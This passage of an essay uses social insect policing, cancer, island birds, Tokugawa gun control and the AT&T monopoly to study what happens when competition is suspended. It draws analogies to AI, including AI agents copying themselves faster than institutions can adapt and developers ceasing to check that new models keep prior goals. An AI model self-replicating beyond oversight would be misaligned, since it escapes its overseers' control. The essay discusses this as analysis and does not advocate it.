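Relatedness may not be the main reason for policing. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between a colony's family structure and the proportion of males that workers produced. In 43 species, workers were more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they produced fewer than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller suggest that policing persists because unchecked egg-laying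 harms the colony: workers who compete to reproduce spend less time foraging and raising young. The Cape honeybee fits this explanation. Its workers can lay female eggs without mating and are as closely related to one another's offspring as to the queen's, but Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks, in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs*, found that they still police. If the explanation is right, bees police for much the same reason that a company discourages its departments from sabotaging each other. But when Hammond and Keller wrote, experiments to measure the harm to colonies had only just begun.

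### Fair meiosis and cancer

Genes can also compete inside a single body. An animal carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and puts only one of them into each sperm or egg. Meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, is normally fair, meaning that each copy is equally likely to be passed on. A copy then cannot spread by getting into more sperm or eggs than the other copy, so it spreads only if the animal has more offspring.

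Some stretches of chromosome get into more than half of the sperm or eggs, an effect called meiotic drive. These stretches often carry harmful genes with them. Genes elsewhere in the genome suffer the harm without sharing the advantage, so selection favours those that suppress the drive. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003), recounts how Egbert Leigh compared this to a "parliament of genes" that stops a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest.

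Worker bees police the hive by inspecting eggs and destroying those laid by other workers. Meiosis instead works as a lottery, so genes have nothing to gain by competing. The fishers of Alanya did something similar when they drew lots for their starting spots. A lottery works without anyone having to identify individual cheats, as long as nobody can rig the draw.

Cancer occurs when the suppression fails. A mutant line of cells that divides faster than its neighbours becomes more common within the body, even though it will usually die with the body. Selection among cells can favour such a line because it acts within one lifetime, while selection among animals takes generations. Frank generalises from this that the faster selection can act among the parts than among the wholes, the more damage the parts can do.

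Larger and longer-lived animals should therefore need stricter controls. Mice and humans get cancer at roughly the same rate, although a human body goes through far more cell divisions and so has more chances to develop it. The biologist Leonard Nunney suggested that large, long-lived animals like us have evolved stronger controls on cell growth. By the same reasoning, AI agents that could copy themselves within minutes would be a serious problem for a company or government that takes years to change its rules, and the problem would be worse the longer that institution was meant to last.

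### Coherence at the level above

Frank's central argument is that when the members of a group cannot gain at one another's expense, each can do better only by helping the group do better. He writes an individual's fitness as

*w* = (1 − *ca* − *dz*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

Here *z* is the effort an individual puts into taking resources from its neighbours, *a* is the effort it puts into policing them, and *c* and *d* set how much vigour these efforts use up. A bar marks the group's average. The first factor is the vigour the individual has left. The second is its share of the group's resources, and the third is the group's output, which unpoliced competition reduces. If policing is complete (*ā* = 1), every individual gets an equal share and output is at its maximum.

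Without policing, only kinship limits competition. If competing carries no penalty (*d* = 0), competitive effort settles at 1 − *r*, where *r* is an individual's relatedness to its group, counting itself as a member. In a group of ten unrelated individuals, *r* is 1/10, so competitive effort reaches 0.9 and output falls to a tenth of its maximum. Policing can spread from nothing whenever *r* < 1 − *c*, where *c* is the burden of policing, so in this group it can spread if *c* is below 0.9. Identical clones have *r* = 1 and need no policing because they gain nothing by outcompeting one another. This may also apply to copies of one AI system. When members differ in strength, the strongest do most of the policing because it takes a smaller fraction of what they have.

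Biologists have disagreed about what keeps an animal's cells from competing with one another. John Maynard Smith thought that they hardly compete because they all descend from a single cell and are nearly identical. Leo Buss thought that mutations arise often enough that bodies also need policing. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argues that restraint among relatives is not enough to produce increasingly complex societies, and that policing and fair reproduction create "functional coherence" in the group.

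A beehive is functionally coherent, meaning that its parts work together, but it isn't a coherent maximizer, since it has no consistent ranking of all possible outcomes. Policing in the hive still prevents the same kind of waste that is supposed to put inconsistent AI agents at a disadvantage. Similarly, if a company's sales staff keep the commission on their own deals, hide customers from one another and undercut each other's prices, pooling the commissions stops much of this and makes the company a tougher rival to other companies.

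A government that merged its country's AI developers into one project could have the same effect. Selection among those developers would stop, but selection among states would continue, and the country would compete as a more unified whole. Suspending selection within a group may therefore make the group more unified when it competes with other groups.

This outcome is far from guaranteed. Frank warns that worker policing by itself only shifts reproduction from workers to the queen, and need not make the colony more efficient. Workers who cannot reproduce might put their energy into the colony instead, but in 2003 nobody had shown that they do. Policing can even increase selfish effort, as individuals invest more in evading it. If that effort has little downside, it can build up to a level that would ruin the group once policing stopped. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high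 internal pressure does no harm until someone brings it to the surface. Merged AI laboratories might likewise compete harder for the government's favour than they once did for customers. If a later government broke up the project, the laboratories would then be better at fighting one another than before.

Policing also depends on competition between groups. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, modelled selection within and among families of siblings. Within a family, selection works against policing, because it lowers an individual's own fitness while everyone shares the benefit. Among families, selection favours policing, because well-policed families produce more offspring. A singleton would have no better-policed rival to replace it if its internal policing lapsed, so it would have to maintain that policing deliberately. This might at least be quicker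 than evolution, which in the model approaches the best combination of policing and restraint so slowly that few species would last long enough to reach it.

### Island birds and relaxed selection

Selection for a trait can also weaken without policing. Birds that colonise remote islands often leave their predators behind, and more than 1,000 separate lineages of island birds have lost the ability to fly. *Predictable evolution toward flightlessness in volant island birds* (Wright, Steadman and Witt, 2016) investigated whether island birds that still fly are also evolving toward flightlessness.

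They first compared the weights of flight muscles from more than 8,000 carcasses of 868 species. The 38 species found only on islands had smaller flight muscles for their body weight than their continental relatives. They then measured museum skeletons from 366 populations on 80 islands in the Caribbean and the Pacific, covering nine families of birds. They compared the length of the keel, the ridge of the breastbone to which the flight muscles attach, with the length of a bone in the lower leg. Birds had smaller keels and longer legs where there were fewer predators. The number of raptor species and the presence or absence of native predatory mammals together explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.50). Island area alone explained 28%.

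These are comparisons between islands, and nobody watched a population change. The effect of predators is also hard to isolate, because islands with few birds of prey have few land birds of any kind (R² = 0.90), and so fewer competitors. Still, the number of birds of prey was consistently a slightly better predictor than the number of all land birds. A second comparison, *Morphological evolution in island birds* (Ponti and colleagues, 2025), found only part of the same pattern. It paired 796 island birds with their closest mainland relatives, and the island birds had rounder wings and longer legs but not shorter wings.

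Most island birds have kept the ability to fly. Wright says in National Geographic's *On islands even flying birds are edging towards flightlessness* that none of the species in the 2016 study was close to losing it. Hummingbirds and kingfishers have to fly to feed, so an island without predators removes only one of their reasons for flying.

Flight muscles probably shrink because they take a lot of energy to maintain. When predators disappear, a fast escape is less useful, but the muscle needs as much energy as before. Selection then favours losing the part of the muscle that served only for escape, so it is reversed rather than suspended. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (2022) draws the same distinction. A useless trait that does not reduce fitness can last for a very long time, because only the slow build-up of random mutations erodes it. In arthropod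 species that have become asexual, for example, females seem to have lost more of their sexual traits than males have. Such traits are more likely to reduce fitness in females, while males appear too rarely for selection to have much effect on theirs.

Selection removes a useless trait much faster when the trait does more to reduce survival and reproduction. Suppose 90% of a population has a trait that is no longer useful. If selection divides the ratio of individuals with the trait to those without it by 1.05 in each generation, the trait's share falls to 10% in 90 generations. If selection divides the ratio by only 1.01, this takes about 440 generations, and if the trait does no harm, selection never removes it. Flight seems to be one of the more harmful traits to keep when it is no longer useful. *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* (2019) estimates that a bird on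 Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, became flightless in less than 130,000 years, which is among the fastest cases on record.

### When predators reached the islands

The birds' protection depended on distance, and it ended when people crossed the sea with rats and pigs. According to *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (2023), even small human populations rapidly devastated the birds of the islands they settled by hunting, clearing land and introducing other animals. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* (2026) found that flightlessness significantly influenced which island birds died out. Rails, a family of mostly ground-living birds, suffered especially badly. *Characterizing the spatio-temporal threats, conservation hotspots and conservation gaps* (2021) counts 26 species of rail lost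 since 1500, all on islands. Twenty were flightless, one could fly, and there is too little evidence to tell whether the other five could.

The extinctions also hide how often birds lost flight. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* (2026) points out that counting only living species gives an underestimate. History may have a similar bias, since a state that gave up competing and was then conquered is easy to overlook.

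### Would AI agents lose their coherence?

If the comparison with island birds holds, how coherent agents remain after rivalry ends depends on the resources needed to maintain coherence and on its uses beyond competition. A monopolist's agents would still have long tasks to finish, just as island hummingbirds still have to fly to feed, so the monopolist would keep training and selecting versions for whatever consistency helped with those tasks.

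Some kinds of consistency might be expensive enough to decline without competition. For example, a developer without rivals might save money by no longer checking that each new model keeps the goals of the last. But the training that makes an agent competent could also make it consistent at no extra expense. In that case, a monopoly or a treaty might at most suspend selection for consistency.

Useless traits in birds decay partly because genes mutate. The comparison fails here because a company can copy a model without errors, so a useless trait could last as long as the company kept using that model. Changes would still appear when the company retrained the model or rewrote its instructions, as they did when Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random.

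Developers can also design variation, while birds have to wait for a mutation. If a company could reliably measure single-mindedness, it could try to train the next version of its agents to be less single-minded instead of waiting 90 generations. It could also undo the change, whereas Wright and colleagues describe the loss of flight as irreversible.

A country whose agents had become less competitive under a treaty would therefore be better off than the rails if a rival broke the agreement. It could bring back its old models, as long as it had kept them and noticed the breach in time. But every other party could do the same, so the old agents could be brought back even after decades of compliance.

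## Tokugawa Japan: firearms under a single ruler

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868 as shoguns, military rulers who governed in the emperor's name. For more than a century before that, regional lords called daimyo had fought one another for territory, and guns had become one of their main weapons. Under the Tokugawa the lords kept their domains and their soldiers but stopped going to war, and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries. The shogun came close to being a singleton within Japan, but he had no authority abroad, where armies and gunmakers continued to compete.

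### How civil war spread the gun

In 1543 a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the island of Tanegashima. The traders had matchlocks, guns that fire when a burning cord touches the powder. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), the island's lord immediately bought two and ordered a sword maker to copy them. Other lords soon wanted them too. In 1592 the army of the Date family, who ruled the domain of Sendai, had two gunners for every archer, and by 1600 it had six.

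In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman explains such rapid change with what he calls a tournament model. He argues that rulers improve gunpowder weapons when they fight constantly, spend heavily on war, rely on those weapons and can easily adopt one another's advances. Japan's warlords met all these conditions. They worked out how to fire continuous volleys, perhaps before Europeans did, devised new siege tactics and widened roads to move their armies faster.

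Three successive warlords then unified the country. The last, Tokugawa Ieyasu, won the decisive battle in 1600 and destroyed his remaining enemies in 1615. By the middle of the century no lord dared to challenge the shogun.

Even with peace at home, a united Japan could have kept improving its weapons by fighting abroad. Ieyasu's predecessor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had invaded Korea in 1592 and 1597, hoping to go on to China. Both invasions failed, partly because the Japanese navy couldn't protect the supply lines. Hoffman argues that China's size discouraged another attempt, and that the expense of a bigger navy could have wiped out any gains. Japan did conquer the small Ryukyu Islands in 1609, and in 1637 it considered attacking Spanish Manila with Dutch help, but it fought no more large foreign wars until the late nineteenth century.

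Nobody tried to invade Japan either. Hoffman notes that the shogunate would have spent heavily on war if anyone had. For a time, Japan had the kind of defensive advantage Assadi describes, and the shogun could neglect his weapons without losing territory.

### Licences, hostages and checkpoints

The shogunate controlled both gunmakers and the lords who might buy their guns. In 1607 it made Nagahama, a leading gunmaking centre, the authorised place of production. Smiths there had to report sales to the shogunate in Edo (now Tokyo), and officials warned them against travelling to other provinces or sharing their methods. The government later paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would have less reason to seek unauthorised customers.

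The shogunate limited the lords' fortifications and their building of ocean-going ships. It also required them to spend long periods in Edo and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Travelling with a large retinue and maintaining a second household used up money that might have paid for a rebellion. Guards at checkpoints on the main roads looked for guns entering Edo and hostages leaving it.

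Restrictions on foreign contact also made it harder for a lord to arrange his own supply of weapons from a European captain. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and confined Dutch traders to a small island in Nagasaki harbour. Japan was never completely closed, since Chinese, Korean and other Asian trade continued, and the Association for Asian Studies' *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* refers to the "alleged" creation of a closed country.

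These controls did not catch everyone. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftspeople to learn gunmaking at Kunitomo, one of the main gunmaking towns, then set up a hidden gun works in his own domain. It made weapons until the nineteenth century, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*. The peace survived this evasion, perhaps because a lord with secret guns still had a family in Edo and neighbours who would side with the shogun. Verification could be incomplete as long as rebellion remained too risky.

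### Did Japan give up the gun?

Many English-speaking readers know this history from *Giving Up the Gun*, a short 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese turned away from firearms after 1637 and went back to the sword for over 200 years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin also thought the episode proved that a country could be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. In a mostly friendly review, *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) could not see how it proved that.

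Japanese historians have rejected the central claim as well. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their objections, the first of which concerns Hideyoshi's "sword hunt" of 1588. The first article of his order required peasants to hand over swords, bows, spears and firearms, but the second mentioned only swords. Officials enforced the order mainly against swords, because its purpose was to distinguish warriors from everyone else. One list of weapons confiscated in Kaga province records 2,613 long and short swords, 160 spears and no guns.

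Villagers continued to own guns, and in some places they acquired more. In parts of the Kumamoto domain they had 1,630 in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, nearly one for every two households. Peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation nationwide during the Tokugawa period, most of them left over from the civil wars.

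Peasants used these guns to hunt and to drive boars and deer away from their crops. The village typically decided who could be trusted with one. In one case Enomoto cites, villagers refused to renew a man's permission because they thought he was selfish, and gave the gun to someone else.

People largely stopped using guns against one another. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose members used bows, spears or firearms in a dispute over land or water. Some villages with hundreds of weapons avoided fighting one another for fear of the government's response. Lords and peasants also tacitly agreed not to shoot at each other. Peasants brought guns to protests but fired them only as signals, and a lord who opened fire risked losing his legitimacy.

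The main exception was the uprising at Amakusa and Shimabara in 1637–38 by an estimated 14,000 peasants from two domains. The government sent about 120,000 men and still struggled to defeat the rebels, many of whom were practised hunters. The lord of one domain confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, but his successor returned them in 1639, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japan renounced firearms.

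Gun production in the port of Sakai rose from about 290 a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, long after the civil wars had ended. The authorities had begun to license guns for hunting and crop protection, which created new demand. Output then fell sharply as the shogunate extended its restrictions to the whole country. By about 1700 Sakai was making at most 500 guns a year, and by one count fewer than 50.

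Perrin's claims about technical progress are better supported. Kunitomo's smiths made barrels lighter and added screws to their locks, but they stayed with the matchlock. By about 1700, Western European armies had replaced it with the flintlock, which strikes a spark instead of using a burning cord. The Japanese had known about flintlocks since 1643, and a Dutch captain presented one to the shogun in 1721, but they remained gifts and curiosities. Selection for better weapons had stopped, and no comparable pressure favoured a return to the sword. The old guns survived because they had other uses, as flight does for island hummingbirds.

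### What people competed for instead

The lords still cared a lot about their standing relative to one another. Their processions to Edo displayed this standing to everyone on the road, and under rules of 1721 a lord could bring roughly five times as many mounted warriors as one with half his income. The best-selling books of the period were rosters of lords and samurai, with their family histories, crests and official posts. Booksellers could update the rosters several times a year as people changed posts, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai*. Merchants bought them to find out where to deliver goods and whom they were dealing with.

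Guns became part of this contest for rank. Important officials displayed fine muskets at home, as MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* describes, and shoguns and lords paraded gunners in their processions. In 1606 one shogun took 20,000 men on a hunt that was also a military exercise and a show of authority. Galindo García (2026) argues in *Tools and regalia* that the same kind of weapon could be a tool or an emblem depending on its owner's position. Peasants needed guns that were easy to repair and lords wanted guns that looked expensive, so neither had much reason to ask for guns that fired faster in battle.

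Warriors also turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and secret teachings. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, contrasts the Japanese emphasis on individual marksmanship with the massed fire of Western armies. Selection was redirected, because a school gained pupils through its master's skill and prestige, whether or not its methods would win a battle.

Commercial competition continued too, but the licensing system distorted it. Smiths in Kunitomo could not accept private orders until 1731, and those in Sakai could not until 1746. Rural buyers who could not get a licensed gun went to local smiths or bought one secretly. The established workshops therefore lost customers to less regulated rivals, and many of their smiths went out of business or changed trades. A licensed gunmaker's success depended on official orders and permissions, so a better firing mechanism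 did little to help him.

### Perry's ships and the fall of the shogunate

Japanese writers recognised the foreign threat long before it arrived. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai urged the adoption of foreign weapons, and in 1842 the scholar Sakuma Shozan criticised Edo's coastal defences. Britain's victory over China in the Opium War led some Japanese to study Western gunnery. Order in the countryside was also weakening. From the 1840s, villagers near Edo increasingly treated their guns as weapons again because they feared armed gangs.

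The American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with a squadron of warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate had known for more than a month that he was coming, but it could not catch up on two centuries of weapons development in that time.

Japan then rearmed quickly, with a weapon that was about to become obsolete. Hoya describes an 1855 plan to manufacture 10,000 guns, of which contractors had made 8,000 by 1861. These were smoothbore muskets based on a Dutch model. Western armies were already changing to rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and keep it on course. In one test, 20 men fired ten shots each at a large target 400 yards away. They hit it with 4.5% of their shots from smoothbore muskets and 52.5% from Minié rifles, an early military rifle.

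Two centuries of refined marksmanship did not close such a gap. In 1865 experts in Western and Japanese gunnery held a contest before the lord of Satsuma, a powerful domain in the south-west. A matchlock master and his best pupils repeatedly missed a metal plate at 200 yards, and their few hits barely marked it. An eleven-year-old boy with an American rifle then hit it with every shot, and his bullets went halfway through the metal.

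Rearmament also created a political problem. The shogunate could not afford to defend Japan alone, so it had to let the lords rearm, which it had spent two centuries preventing. Satsuma imported about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. Choshu, another south-western domain, had riflemen who spread out, took cover and reloaded without standing up. A warrior who watched them fight the shogun's allies in 1866 noticed that none of them carried a spear. The shogunate also converted its own army to rifles, but this meant recruiting conscripts, which undermined the position of the warrior class it depended on.

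Satsuma and Choshu led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in the war of 1868–69. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, treats the fighting as more than a by-product of political upheaval, because new weapons and military reforms contributed to the change. No foreign army conquered Japan, but the arrival of outsiders restarted the competition among the lords, and the shogun lost.

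This fits Bostrom's claim that a local power which opts out of competition is eventually outcompeted, but about 215 years passed between the defeat of the 1637–38 uprising and Perry's arrival. A dominant ruler can evidently halt a military competition for many generations, even with many weapons still in private hands and some secret production, but only while outsiders are unable or unwilling to intervene. The shogunate had little control over that.

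Keeping old technology in storage also gives a country only limited protection. Japan had kept well over 100,000 matchlocks, but they were of little use against rivals who had gone on improving their guns. How long a country can safely stop improving its weapons therefore depends on how fast others advance. Foreign guns improved slowly for most of the Tokugawa period, but in the 1850s and 1860s a new musket could be out of date within six years.

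## The Bell System: a telephone monopoly under regulation

For most of the twentieth century, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran almost the entire US telephone network. Like the gunmakers of Kunitomo, it had little to fear from rivals and depended heavily on officials. But its technology kept advancing. Its laboratories produced the transistor and the solar cell, while its lawyers and engineers spent decades keeping other companies' equipment off its lines.

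### How AT&T got its monopoly

AT&T faced a surge of competition in the early 1900s. Its president, Theodore Vail, responded by buying independent telephone companies and refusing to connect many of the rest. Vail called competition and regulation "inconsistent with each other", according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. The promise of telephone service for everyone became the argument for a single company.

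The Justice Department sued AT&T in July 1913, while the postmaster general was pressing for federal ownership. AT&T settled in December through a letter from Nathan Kingsbury, one of its executives, known as the "Kingsbury Commitment". According to the Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?*, AT&T agreed to sell $30 million of shares in the telegraph company Western Union, let competitors connect to its network, and sell an equal share of lines for every new local system it acquired.

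The promise did little to shrink the company. AT&T bought about 221,000 telephone stations from 1914 to 1917 and sold about 43,000, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The interconnection rule may have helped AT&T, since independent companies that could use AT&T's long-distance lines had less reason to build their own. In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act allowed telephone companies to merge if regulators approved, which ended the Commitment. Over the next 13 years the federal regulator approved 271 of 274 acquisitions.

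According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), AT&T's operating companies controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones by 1956. They bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. These firms and the research company, Bell Laboratories, formed the Bell System, which employed 598,000 people.

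A household that disliked its telephone service usually could not switch to another company. Western Electric did not have to make better telephones than other manufacturers, because its main customers were other Bell companies. AT&T still competed with other firms for engineers and investors' money, and it needed the goodwill of regulators, Congress and the armed forces.

### Basic research and foreign attachments

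When AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which branch of science would help with telephones. The managers therefore paid for work in fields from metallurgy to psychology, assuming that some part of so large a company would find a use for it. In 1950 the laboratories had 6,000 employees, including about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers. Four of them later won Nobel Prizes in physics.

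A firm with rivals would have found a long-term commitment to research hard to justify, because a competitor might profit from a discovery first. AT&T could expect to own the network for decades, and American Heritage's *1980s American Telephone And Telegraph Company* links its directors' commitment to that expectation. But the laboratories' ideas did not always reach customers. A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of the inventions they covered.

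Outsiders had a harder time getting their ideas adopted. AT&T's terms of service prohibited "foreign attachments", meaning anything the company had not supplied. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a call. It had no electrical parts, yet AT&T objected to it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, took AT&T's side. In *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956), an appeals court overruled the FCC, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them privately without harming the public.

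Thomas Carter's Carterfone let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. In 1968 the FCC ruled in its favour and struck down AT&T's general ban on attaching other companies' equipment to the telephone network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it to connect such equipment directly. That requirement lasted until the FCC wrote its own technical standards in the 1970s.

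AT&T argued that poorly made equipment could damage a network everyone relied on. This concern was reasonable for some devices, but hardly for a plastic cup. AT&T also had a conflict of interest, because it judged whether rivals' products were safe while selling the alternatives.

### How a regulated monopolist can profit from waste

Under rate-of-return regulation, a monopolist may charge enough to pay its running expenses and earn a set percentage on its capital, such as cables, exchanges and buildings. In *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out how a firm would maximise profit under such a rule and applied the model to the American telephone and telegraph industry.

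Suppose investors will supply capital for 6% a year, and the regulator allows the firm to earn 8%. Every dollar of capital then earns the firm two cents of profit a year, as long as customers will pay the permitted prices. If *K* is the firm's capital, *s* the permitted return and *r* the return investors require, profit is (*s* − *r*)*K*. The firm can't increase *s* or reduce *r*, so it looks for ways to increase *K*.

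Imagine the firm can provide the same telephone service in two ways. Plan A uses more staff, and Plan B uses more machinery.

| Per year, except capital | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100m | $200m |
| Running expenses | $20m | $16m |
| Payment to investors at 6% | $6m | $12m |
| Full cost of the service | $26m | $28m |
| Permitted revenue at 8% | $28m | $32m |
| Profit | $2m | $4m |

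Plan B wastes $2 million a year but doubles the firm's profit. Customers pay $4 million more for the same service, and half of the increase covers the waste while the other half goes to shareholders. If $32 million is the most that customers would pay, an unregulated monopolist would choose Plan A, charge the full $32 million and make $6 million. Customers would be no better off, but the service would use fewer resources. The waste therefore comes from the regulator's formula, since a monopolist without the formula would increase its profit by cutting expenses.

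Changing the permitted return does not easily solve the problem. At 6% the firm makes no profit under either plan, so it has no reason to prefer the cheaper one. Above 10% it would choose Plan A again, because customers will not pay enough to make the extra capital worthwhile. But a limit that high barely restrains the firm's profits.

The general version has the firm choose labour *L*, at wage *w*, and capital *K* to maximise *R* − *wL* − *rK*, where *R* is revenue. The regulator requires that *R* − *wL* be no more than *sK*. When this limit binds, the firm hires labour up to the usual point, where another unit brings in just enough revenue to pay for itself. But it keeps adding capital until the last dollar's worth brings in only

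*r* − [*λ*/(1 − *λ*)] × (*s* − *r*)

Here *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1, is the additional profit the firm would make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar. If *λ* is 0.5 in the example, the expression comes to 6% − 2% = 4%, so the firm behaves as though capital cost a third less than it does.

Averch and Johnson also showed that such a firm might expand into other regulated markets where it loses money. Suppose it invests $50 million in a telegraph business that earns 5%, or $2.5 million a year. Investors require 6%, or $3 million, so the business loses $0.5 million a year. But if the regulator calculates one return for the whole firm and allows 8%, the firm may earn another $4 million. The $1.5 million that the telegraph business doesn't earn comes from higher telephone prices, provided telephone customers will pay them. After paying investors, the firm is $1 million better off,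 and it may have driven out a telegraph company that could provide the service at a lower cost.

This is an especially clear case of redirected selection. In this model, the monopolist has no rivals for customers but still pursues the single goal of profit as consistently as any competitive firm. The plans that survive inside it are those that score well under the regulator's formula. A monopoly AI developer whose permitted profit depended on its investment would have a similar reason to build more data centres than it needed.

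Tests on real firms have given the theory mixed support. Most used electricity companies, which were numerous enough to compare. In the mid-1970s Léon Courville, Robert Spann and Craig Petersen each reported evidence that regulated power companies used too much capital, while William Boyes found no such effect. One difficulty for the theory is that regulators do not recalculate prices continuously. Between reviews, a firm whose prices are fixed keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to cut waste of every kind. Paul Joskow argued that regulators mainly wanted to avoid price increases and often left a firm alone if it did not ask for one. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a 1987 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, still described as open questions what brings a company to a hearing and what motivates the regulator.

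The incentive follows from the model's assumptions, but how much capital it wasted in practice remains uncertain. The waste is hard to estimate for AT&T in particular because there was no second Bell System for comparison.

### What happened when Bell's patents became free

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, this time to separate it from Western Electric and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, successfully lobbied to keep the Bell System whole. Under the consent decree of January 1956, a settlement with the force of a court order, AT&T kept Western Electric. In exchange it had to license its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

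The decree made 7,820 patents freely available without changing who controlled the telephone market, which gave Watzinger and colleagues an unusual chance to study the effect of free access separately from a change in market control. Inventors who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it, so citations provide a rough count of follow-on inventions. Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents belonging to others, matched by publication year, technology field and number of citations up to 1949.

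From 1949 to 1954 other companies cited both groups at almost the same rate. They began citing the Bell patents more than the other group in 1955, when the likely terms of the settlement were becoming known, and the difference disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Between those years, other companies cited a Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the expected 0.115. Citations from individual inventors and young, small companies rose by 32%, and those from everyone else by only 6%.

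General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had arrangements to use Bell's patents, and their citations didn't increase. This suggests that the decree, rather than a general rise in invention in Bell's fields, caused the increase among other companies. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that the additional inventions were worth at most $5.7 billion. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made any of them without free access to the patents.

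Nearly all of the increase was outside telecommunications, even though telephone and telegraph equipment accounted for about 42% of the patents. Makers of measuring instruments and audio equipment could sell whatever they developed. A telephone maker could now use Bell's technology for free, but Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless without a market.

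The decree made it easier to produce new variants everywhere, but new telephone equipment, unlike semiconductors, had no way to spread by being better. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later called the antitrust suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

The decree also led Bell to shift its research toward communications, the only business open to it, and a larger share of its patents concerned that field. There was little sign that Bell was doing less research overall. Its laboratories continued to grow, from 10,000 people in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and it filed only slightly fewer patents than it would have if it had kept its earlier share of each field. Watzinger and colleagues think regulation gave it little incentive to cut research.

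### Do protected managers relax?

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. On this view, people who run a protected firm use their freedom to avoid difficult decisions. They make less effort than Averch and Johnson's monopolist, who works hard at the wrong task.

Monopolies are too few and too different from one another to make this easy to test. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied a different kind of protection. During the 1980s many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. In a hostile takeover, an outsider buys control of a firm against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Each law covered the firms incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware firm and the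 other by a Californian firm, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. A recession in New York would affect both factories.

Their data covered manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995. After a law passed, wages in the protected firms rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for office workers. The firms became less likely to close or sell a plant, by roughly 2.5 percentage points a year against an average of 9%, and less likely to build or buy one, by about 2 points against an average of 6.5%. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the firms neither grew nor shrank. Productivity and return on capital fell slightly, although the result for return on capital weakened when Bertrand and Mullainathan allowed for different trends in large and small plants.

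Managers seem to have avoided the unpleasantness of closing old plants and the effort of opening new ones, and they may have paid higher wages partly to avoid conflict. This does not look like empire-building, in which managers expand the firm to make themselves more important, except at head offices and similar sites, where staff numbers rose by around 10%.

Some legal scholars doubt that the laws made much difference. Most firms could already deter a hostile bidder with a "poison pill", which lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a certain size. If these scholars are right, the laws added little to managers' protection, and something else may explain part of the results.

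A takeover law also leaves competition for customers in place, so these firms were not monopolies. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) compares firms in more and less competitive industries. After the laws passed, performance dropped significantly in the less competitive industries and hardly at all in the competitive ones. Wages and overheads rose only where competition was weak. Apparently either competition or the threat of takeover was enough to keep managers working hard, and they relaxed when both were weak. AT&T faced neither pressure, because it had few competitors and was far too large for most raiders to buy.

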